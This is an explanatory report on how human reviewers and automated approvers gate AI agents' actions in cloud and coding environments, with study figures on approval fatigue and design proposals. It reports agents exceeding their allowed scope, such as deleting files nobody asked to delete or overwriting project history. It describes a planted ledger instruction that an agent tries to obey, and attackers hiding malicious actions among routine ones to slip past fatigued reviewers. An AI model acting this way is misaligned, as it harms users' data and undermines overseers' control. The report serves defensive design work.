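| Feature | What the products do |
|---|---|
| What the user approves | Mostly single commands or tool calls. Some products ask about file edits, wider permissions or, like Devin, a whole plan |
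| How finely | Mostly one command at a time, but sometimes a tool, a plan or a whole session |
| What triggers a prompt | Depending on the product, every action, a step outside the sandbox (a restricted environment), a high risk rating, a dangerous pattern or a rule the user has set |
| Options | Most often allow, deny and a way to remember the choice. LangChain also lets the user edit the action |
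| Measures against fatigue | Most often "always allow". Some products approve everything inside the sandbox or let the user turn off prompts |

The usual remedy for too many prompts is an "always allow" option, but each click on it weakens the gate by adding to what the agent can do without asking. Wang and colleagues found that few products let users narrow those permissions again. Sandboxes avoid this problem, but only if someone has set their limits correctly.

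The most informative displays, which show file edits line by line or present a readable plan, are the least common. The typical prompt shows one raw command. For the quiet server, it would show a termination command with a 19-character identifier, and few approvers would know which machine that is.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links both weaknesses to reported problems with how agents handle files. User review played a part in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. One such command, `python3 setup.py`, looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

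### How often people catch a bad request

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after seeing too many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides first-hand data on it. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts about single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. But 62% of users have turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

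To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated approver blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

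The automated approver let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only 6 of those. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the approver that did better in this test. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people may take more care with their own production account.

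People without a software background did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven, but 12 of them let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

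Participants in another group first wrote rules to allow each type of action, prohibit it or require a prompt. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Most of their rules (114 of 140) required a prompt, and participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. In a third group, an automated reviewer correctly passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, but they still approved 46% of them.

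With the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers refused 76% of unsafe requests, compared with 14% in Anthropic's. The screen alone can't explain the gap, because the participants and requests also differed. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers judged only twelve requests, half of them unsafe, and had no other work to do. Anthropic's testers were writing code and met one dangerous command among many routine ones. An approver who sees a few production changes a week is probably closer to the volunteers, while a developer who answers prompts all day is closer to the testers. The number of requests may therefore matter as much as the design of the screen.

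A better screen can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested several ways of presenting a browser agent's work, with twelve participants in each of three studies. The final design, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster. Accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and participants who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This is another reason not to let the agent's explanation dominate the approval screen. A company testing a new screen should count the bad requests people catch instead of asking whether they like it.

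### Automated approvers

In April, Wang and colleagues found no product that left the safety decision to a model alone. In August, Anthropic made an automated approver the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans for individuals and teams. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a separate model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and quickly decides whether each command looks safe. If a command doesn't, the model checks it again more carefully. If the command still looks unsafe, the agent has to find another way. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

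The approver does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for a bad command. It also doesn't see the results of the agent's commands, which keeps out any instructions planted in files or web pages. Without those results, however, it can't tell whether the agent found a server's identifier in a list or made it up.

In the test with 1,053 commands, the automated approver's success rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. In an earlier test on Anthropic's own traffic, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user allowed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

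An outside test produced much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 operations tasks, such as restarting services and deleting old files. The agents' automated approvers let through 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files without specifying that only their own should go. The agent selects a colleague's files as well, and the approver allows it.

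Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The agent and its approver therefore had the same blind spot. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to the request and submitted the same actions again, all three approvers improved:

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, rule missing | Forbidden actions approved, rule stated | Permitted actions blocked, rule missing | Permitted actions blocked, rule stated |
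|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The counts of forbidden actions are small, with only 24 for Claude Code. They also come from tasks with deliberately incomplete requests, so they do not measure how often approvers fail in ordinary use.

A stronger model did not solve the problem, as Codex's approver let through 82 of 84 forbidden actions with one, instead of 77. Facts about the target, such as its owner, also made little difference on their own. In a separate comparison across models, approvers allowed 58% of forbidden actions without these facts and 59% with them. Once the request contained the rule, adding the facts reduced the share from 9% to 1%. An approver needs both, because knowing that the finance team owns the quiet server doesn't help unless a rule protects that team's servers.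 Stating the rules also helped the agents, which proposed no forbidden actions in 384 new runs with the rules in the request.

The agent and the approver can also fail together if both read the same malicious text. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker who can mislead the agent's model may also be able to mislead the model that checks the agent. AWS therefore advises companies to use fixed rules to decide how risky a request is, rather than a model that has read the same untrusted text.

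Model approvers also benefit from a trusted display. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill found that showing 15 models a view rendered by trusted code raised the share of altered requests they detected from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless near misses, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. People caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in the test, but it measured routine clicking, not careful review of a single change. For the quiet server, an automated approver can reject an obviously bad proposal before anyone spends time on it. If it accepts a permanent deletion, a person from the team that owns the server should still decide, using the generated screen, because the automated approver may not know about the payroll either.

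### Context and deadlines for reviewers

AWS warns that review becomes a formality if reviewers see only the proposed action. Before notifying a reviewer, the system should store the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the data behind it and the possible consequences. Reviewers should be able to open this record in the secure application where they approve or reject the request, and the main points should be highlighted so they don't have to search raw logs. If a reviewer works by email, AWS suggests sending a short-lived link to the record. The agent's reasoning should carry the same "not verified" label as its summary.

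Step Functions can enforce a deadline and pass an unanswered request to someone else. With the simpler confirmation feature of Amazon Bedrock Agents, the customer's application has to do both. An unanswered request should go first to another member of the team that owns the quiet server, because a manager who has never heard of the server is more likely to approve the request on trust.

The deadline for a decision is separate from the manifest's expiry. The company could give reviewers four hours to decide and still issue a manifest that lasts five minutes, because the approval service sets the expiry after the decision. But the facts on the screen may be four hours old when the reviewer decides. The gate should refresh them when the reviewer opens the request and again when they click "approve". If a relevant fact has changed, such as a new load balancer, the gate should show the updated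 facts and request approval again.

AWS also recommends recording who reviewed each request, when they were notified, when they answered, what they decided and whether the request was escalated. Companies should check these records regularly for signs of fatigue. One sign is an approval within two seconds of opening the screen, since volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 33 seconds with the consequence screen. But a slow response doesn't prove that the reviewer understood the request. To test understanding, a company could occasionally insert dangerous requests that the executor will never carry out, as Anthropic did, and count how many its reviewers refuse.

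## Which writes should wait for approval, and what does waiting cost?

Reviewers catch fewer bad requests as the number of requests grows, so a company has to choose which writes a person looks at. The three main options are to have a person approve each consequential write, approve the rules that code then applies to writes, or approve a whole task.

### Approving a write, a rule or a task

The case for having a person approve each consequential write is that they may know something important that the rules leave out. A rule about processor use doesn't mention payroll, but a colleague from the payroll team could point it out in a minute. When a deletion is permanent, a mistake does far more harm than that minute's delay. According to Cybersecurity Dive, official guidance supports human approval for the most dangerous actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic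 AI services* (2026) recommends it "where the cost of error is high", for example before an agent deletes critical records. Microsoft's agent for operating Azure systems goes further and, according to Microsoft's *Run modes*, asks before every write to Azure infrastructure unless the customer switches it to autonomous mode.

Supporters of policy code reply that it applies a rule the same way to the four-hundredth request as to the first, at any hour and within milliseconds. A company can also test a rule before relying on it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe the usual order: deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules pass low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. In one worked example, an agent has five minutes to deal with each alert in a telecoms network. It fixes low-priority faults itself and passes faults of the two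 highest priorities to people. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) likewise accepts automated responses to security incidents if they are pre-approved, narrowly scoped and reversible.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts such a policy into one line:

Escalate ⇔ p_success < τ ∨ action ∈ A_irreversible ∨ cost > B_auto

The agent asks a person for approval if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold τ, if the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or if the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. Code can check the list and the cost. The estimate is less reliable, because an agent that has confused staging with production may still estimate a very high chance of success.

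The argument for approving whole tasks is that single commands are hard to judge alone. A repair may take forty commands, each of which depends on the result of the one before. A reviewer can hardly judge the twenty-seventh command without following the entire repair, but can judge whether the agent should spend an hour repairing this database. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows Claude Code users moving away from approving each action as they gain experience. Newer users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

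Anthropic sells Claude Code, and most of its users write software, which they can test before release. Interrupting the agent is a weaker safeguard in a production cloud account, where a change can finish before anyone can stop it, as the PocketOS deletion did in nine seconds.

| | Each write | Policy code | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person decides | Whether this change should happen | Which changes are always acceptable | What the agent may do, where and for how long |
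| Example | Terminate the quiet server? | Agents may terminate servers only in the test account | Clean up the test account until 17:00 |
| What gets through | Mistakes that a tired reviewer misses | Cases that the rule's author did not foresee | Any harmful write inside the boundary |

### Reversibility, predictability and attention

Much of the disagreement arises because the three sides have different kinds of write in mind. If an agent gives a test server too little memory, someone can correct it afterwards, so supervision during the task is enough. If it deletes the only copy of a database, only a decision before the write helps. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million tool calls by customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. That sample includes reads and ordinary edits to code, so the share among cloud writes is probably higher.

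Policy authors also need to be able to predict the effects of the changes their code allows. A rule can safely allow an agent to add a `reviewed` tag if no policy depends on that tag. The effect of a new database setting on a busy production system is much harder to predict, for reviewers as well as policy authors. In that case, trying the setting on one machine may reveal more than another approval.

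Attention is the hardest of the three to measure. People who favour approving each write tend to assume a careful reviewer, while their critics assume a tired one. Turan (2026) simulated this fatigue in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 coding-agent actions, most of them hard to judge. A language model scored the risk of the less obvious actions, and a simulated reviewer checked those above a threshold. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, after which reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

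| Reviews before fatigue begins | Dangerous actions that got through, everything reviewed | Dangerous actions that got through, best threshold | Share reviewed at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 72% |

Reviewing everything was worse than reviewing about two thirds. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumed fatigue, so a company cannot use the simulation to find its own reviewers' limit. The simulation does show how an attacker could exploit fatigue. When the reviewer received 88% of routine actions, an attacker who hid a malicious action behind 50 routine ones succeeded 40% of the time. When the reviewer received only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 routine actions.

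Turan also asked a language model to label the actions from three points of view. It labeled 45 of the 125 actions safe from the cautious view and 87 from the pragmatic one. Human reviewers might agree more closely, but a company should expect disputes about which writes are risky and settle them in advance.

The three approaches can work together. A task boundary limits what an agent can do, policy code handles the predictable and reversible writes within that limit, and a person decides on the rest.

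### Five effect tiers

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a University of Texas lecture, sorts what an agent does by consequence and reversibility. The cloud examples below are additions to its scheme:

| Tier | Cloud example | Default control |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | List servers and read their measurements | Automatic, with credentials limited to reading |
| Local and reversible | Create a test server in a disposable account that only this agent uses | Automatic, with a record of the changes and a clean-up afterwards |
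| Shared and reversible | Upload a test file to the staging file store | Automatic, with a notice to the team and an identity it can trace |
| External and consequential | Deploy a new version of the booking service to production | A person approves the exact change |
| Irreversible or destructive | Terminate the quiet server and delete its disk | Two people approve, or an engineer uses break-glass access |

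The tier depends on the command's effect, so the same command can belong in different tiers. Terminating a server is a local change in the agent's disposable account but an irreversible one in production. The gate has to look up the account, the attached disks and the owner before it assigns a tier. It shouldn't accept a tier from the agent, which could label a production server as disposable.

*Zero Trust for Agentic Pipelines That Touch Cloud Production* (Patel, 2026) classifies agents instead of writes. Observers only read, advisers draft proposals, and operators make changes with short-lived credentials. A company can combine the two schemes by reserving the upper tiers for a few operators, since observers never need a writer role.

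The lecture offers the tiers as a teaching scheme and reports no test of them. Three kinds of write show where they need refinement.

A write's tier should depend on how many people and systems it can affect, as well as on how easily someone can undo it. Changing one line of a routing rule costs nothing, and an engineer can reverse it in seconds, but this shared, reversible write could cut off every customer before anyone reacts. An approver who sees only the edited line may not foresee the damage, so the approval should cover a staged release. After a series of outages, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, stopped sending configuration changes to its whole network at once and now releases them in stages, checking the network's health along the way.

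Making a private file store public belongs in the irreversible tier, because changing the setting back does not undo the disclosure. Product settings are often too coarse to make such distinctions. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* lists both restarting a web application and granting someone a role as write commands. Both need approval in Review mode, and in autonomous mode the agent can run either immediately if its permissions allow it. A company using the tiers might let the agent restart an application but hold every role grant for approval.

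**Many small writes can add up to a dangerous change.** Suppose a service runs on ten servers and a rule lets an agent stop any one of them as long as another is healthy. The agent could stop nine without breaking the rule. A person might miss the pattern too, especially if the requests went to different reviewers. Huang and Zhou recommend nested limits, such as request limits and spending caps, for actions that are harmless alone and dangerous together. Here the rule should require at least seven running servers and count the stops by every agent. Spending limits have the same weakness if the code tests each purchase separately. With B_auto at $150, an agent can buy ten $100 servers. The gate has to keep a running total and update it in the same atomic step as the approval, or two agents could each spend the last $100.

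### What 400 proposed writes a day cost

All inputs to this illustrative calculation are assumptions. A company's agents propose 400 writes at random times during an eight-hour working day. Reviews take four minutes on average, with a standard deviation of four minutes.

If all 400 daily writes need approval, at four minutes each, the reviews take 1,600 minutes, or 26.7 hours, so the company needs four full-time reviewers. If only 5% need approval, the 20 reviews take 80 minutes, which one engineer can fit around other work.

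Agents also wait for a reviewer to become free. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula from queueing theory for the average wait before work on a task begins:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m/C

Here ρ is the share of the reviewers' time in use, c is the standard deviation of the review time divided by its mean, m is the mean review time and C is the number of reviewers. The formula treats the team as one very fast reviewer, so it is only approximate for four people. With 400 reviews, ρ is 1,600/1,920, or 83%, and the average wait is five minutes.

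If 10% of approvals expire or become outdated before the executor uses them, and each of these needs a new review whose approval can also lapse, the 400 writes need about 444 reviews. This adds only three hours of work, but the wait rises to 12.5 minutes because the reviewers are now busy 93% of the time. At 480 reviews, they would have no spare time and the queue would keep growing.

| | All writes gated | 5% gated |
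|---|---|---|
| Writes that need approval | 400 | 20 |
| Review time | 26.7 hours | 80 minutes |
| Review time with 10% of approvals lapsing | 29.6 hours | 89 minutes |
| Reviewers | 4 | 1 |
| Average wait for a reviewer | 12.5 minutes | 0.9 minutes |

The last figure assumes the engineer is always ready to start. If the engineer takes 15 minutes to notice a request, that delay matters far more than the queue.

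Delays are worse at night. Suppose the agents spread the same 400 proposals over 24 hours while the reviewers work from 9:00 to 17:00. If every write is gated, about 267 requests would be waiting in the morning, after eight hours on average. Even without lapsed approvals, four reviewers would need until about 15:10 to clear them, because new requests keep arriving. If only 5% are gated, 13 requests would be waiting, and one reviewer would finish them before 10:00. The real backlog would probably be smaller, because an agent's work may stop until one write is approved, which delays its next proposal.

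Overloaded reviewers may check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this is rational because every minute spent on one task delays all the others. Reviewers in the model let more low- and medium-risk work through unchecked and spend less time on what they do check. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent whose approvals have become a formality has more autonomy in practice than its policy states. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends a maximum load per reviewer for each risk tier. When requests exceed that limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

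Gating 5% of writes saves about 25 hours of review a day, but the other 380 go ahead without approval. If one in 2,000 of those is harmful, a harmful write will go through about every five days. That may be acceptable if the agent has stopped a staging server that someone can restart, but not if it has made a file store public because the rules wrongly treat that as reversible. Whether the saving is worthwhile therefore depends on which 20 writes are held for approval.

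A 5% share is plausible for coding agents. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports that Cursor's automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. The agent often finds a safer way to continue, so only about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. These are the vendor's own figures, and Gomes and McPeak do not say how many dangerous actions the reviewer misses. Production cloud writes may also need human approval more often than ordinary coding does.

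### The Agent Access Model

In August 2026, Cloudflare published a detailed design for authorising whole tasks. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, argues that a company should make an agent's powers smaller instead of making each decision about them cleverer. A task runs as follows:

1. A person defines a task template once. It could allow a cost-saving agent to read all server measurements and stop servers in the test account.
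2. When a run starts, the system works out the run's ceiling, the most it may ever do. This is the overlap between the template and the powers of both the person who started the task and the agent service, further limited by the resource owners' policies.
3. A broker issues a credential that expires no later than the task. The credential works only with a key held by the harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls. A thief who copies only the credential can't use it.
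4. For each action, the system fixes the complete request, checks it against the remaining powers and sends exactly that request.
5. When certain events occur, such as a read of protected data, the system removes powers from the task. Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet.

If Aₜ is the set of things the task can do after step t, then

Aₜ₊₁ ⊆ Aₜ ⊆ ceiling

so the task's authority can shrink or stay the same but never grow. Nobody can restore a removed power to a running task, not even a person with the right to approve it. Work that needs the power has to start again as a new task.

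Silverlock's example is a nightly finance job that is allowed to fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a summary to the finance team. When the report arrives, the system removes the job's access to the processor and its support desk. The model receives the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey, but the attack fails, even with no person watching, because the job can no longer open support cases.

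In this model, people approve only new or changed templates and individual high-risk actions that the ceiling already allows. For the quiet server, the template could let the agent stop servers without approval but require a person to approve each termination.

The Trust Ratchet is meant mainly to prevent data leaks, and it would not by itself prevent a mistaken deletion. If the ceiling covers twenty servers, the agent can still stop the wrong one. A company could add its own trigger, such as one that removes the power to stop servers after the third stop, but Silverlock concedes that coarse triggers also block legitimate work. The design also assumes that the agent acts for one person or one fixed authority in each task. Silverlock considers it an open problem how an agent can serve several people with different permissions.

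There is little evidence of how the Agent Access Model performs. Silverlock calls it a reference architecture, and Cloudflare's *Everything we launched during Agents Week* says only that it "proposes" a way to secure agents. Cloudflare does run agents on a large scale. In *How we're rethinking work at Cloudflare with Cloudflare OS*, Rhea describes an internal platform that thousands of employees use every week and that applies the related principle that nobody should gain extra access to company data by using AI. However, Rhea does not mention the model, and none of these accounts reports how often shrinking an agent's authority stopped harmful or legitimate actions.

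### PegasusAI Studio

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is already running. PegasusAI Studio, presented in November, lets scientists use AI agents to build and run large computations on shared clusters. The agent acts under the scientist's identity and has no privileges the scientist lacks.

The designers distinguish three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only makes suggestions. At "approve", the default, it makes changes itself but needs confirmation for the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The default treats actions as follows:

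| Action | Approval needed? |
|---|---|
| Read logs, events and documentation | No |
| Edit files in the user's workflow and data directories | No |
| Write elsewhere in the user's home directory | Always |
| Submit a computation to the cluster | Always, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands |

Writes elsewhere in the home directory need approval because they could change the agent's own permission settings. Submissions need approval because they use shared computing time. A single submission may start hundreds of jobs, so one approval can cover a lot of work. The agent can therefore work freely within a boundary and needs approval only when its work would affect others.

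In one case, an agent was helping to reconstruct images of the black hole M87 when two runs failed because software packages were missing. The agent found the cause, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the computation. All 55 jobs succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure. Approval did not prevent a quick repair here, although Thareja and colleagues did not measure how long the approval took.

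The system's developers have not moved any class of action to autopilot because they lack evidence that agents can perform one reliably without human correction. To collect that evidence, the system records whether the user asked the agent for help after each failed run, whether the user ran the computation again, and how that run ended. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion worked. The developers had no answers to analyse when they wrote the paper. Most users so far have been the developers themselves and collaborators who already knew the underlying software, so early answers may not represent other scientists.

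Microsoft sets a looser standard, advising customers to move its Azure agent to autonomous mode when they are "confident in the pattern". It recommends that mode for nonproduction systems and trusted recurring tasks. Confidence can grow just because nothing has gone wrong yet. If an agent has made 50 restarts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the usual 95% bound. To show a rate below 1%, a company needs about 300 restarts without a failure, under similar conditions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommends starting with lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy.

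### Standing approvals and batching

If 12 of the 20 gated writes in the calculation are the same nightly resizing of test databases, one standing approval reduces the daily reviews to eight. It also brings back standing access for those writes, so it should specify the exact action, the allowed targets and values, a maximum number of uses and an expiry date.

Broad permission rules let an agent bypass the approval gate. When a user turns on automated approval in Anthropic's Claude Code, it suspends rules that would let the agent run almost any code, such as blanket permission for shell commands, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. A gate for cloud changes needs to distinguish between broad and narrow rules in the same way.

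Standing approvals also tend to accumulate. Silverlock proposes using the activity log to find permissions that many successful runs never needed, and suggesting their removal to the policy's owner. A person should decide, because an unused permission may be needed for a rare recovery. Repeated refusals also don't justify a wider rule, since an attacker can keep requesting a forbidden action until it looks routine.

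Batching puts several writes into one review. Ten similar tag changes might take ten minutes to review together instead of forty separately. But a reviewer could miss one production server among nine test servers. The gate should group only writes with the same action and environment, mark any that differ from the others, and let the reviewer reject one without rejecting all. The manifest must list every target, because a pattern such as "all servers named `test-*`" could match new servers by the time the executor acts. Batching also makes the first write wait for the last, so it suits nightly maintenance better than outage response.

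### Dry runs, staged rollout and backups

A dry run predicts a write's effects without performing the write. Policy code can then approve writes whose predicted effects are harmless and leave the rest to people. For example, it could approve a saved Terraform plan that only adds tags and hold any plan that deletes a resource or changes a permission. The prediction can be incomplete or outdated, so the executor must still run its final checks.

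In a staged rollout, the executor applies a change to a small part of the system, checks its health, then continues. One approval can cover the whole sequence if the manifest lists the stages, the measurements and the limits at which the executor must stop. Patel also recommends restoring the earlier state automatically when monitoring shows a problem. This works for a new software version that causes errors at once, but a health check the next morning would not reveal that the quiet server runs the payroll on the last day of the month. Stages also don't help much with a disclosure, because the first file store made public may already contain the sensitive files.

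Backups can move a write to a lower tier. If the executor copies the quiet server's disk before terminating it, the company can start a replacement from the copy. But a backup counts only if the company can restore it. The Australian Signals Directorate calls for backups that are recent, tested and protected from unauthorised changes and deletion, so an agent that can delete the original must not be able to delete the copy. Even with a good backup, restoring takes hours and loses any data written after the backup was made. If payroll can't wait for a restoration, terminating its server should still require a person's approval.

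### Break-glass access

Some changes can't wait for the usual approver. If a faulty update takes the booking service offline at 3:00, the company may lose more by waiting until 9:00 for approval than by letting one engineer act alone. Break-glass access is an emergency route for such cases. The UT Austin lecture requires stronger proof of identity, more logging and a review afterwards, and warns against ever treating an operator's absence as permission.

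An agent may report an emergency and prepare the repair, but a person should open the emergency route. Otherwise, a planted instruction could lead the agent to report a false outage, or an agent stuck on a routine task could call it urgent. The on-call engineer could sign in with a hardware key, give a reason and receive a 15-minute session for the affected service. The system would alert a second person immediately, and someone other than the engineer would review the writes the next day.

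The company can reduce the need for break-glass access by approving a few narrow emergency measures in advance, such as disconnecting an infected server from the network while keeping its disk. An agent can then contain the damage at night and leave the permanent repair to a person. The company should count how often engineers use break-glass access. If they use it every week, it has become a second approval route with fewer checks, and the ordinary gate probably needs reviewers at night.
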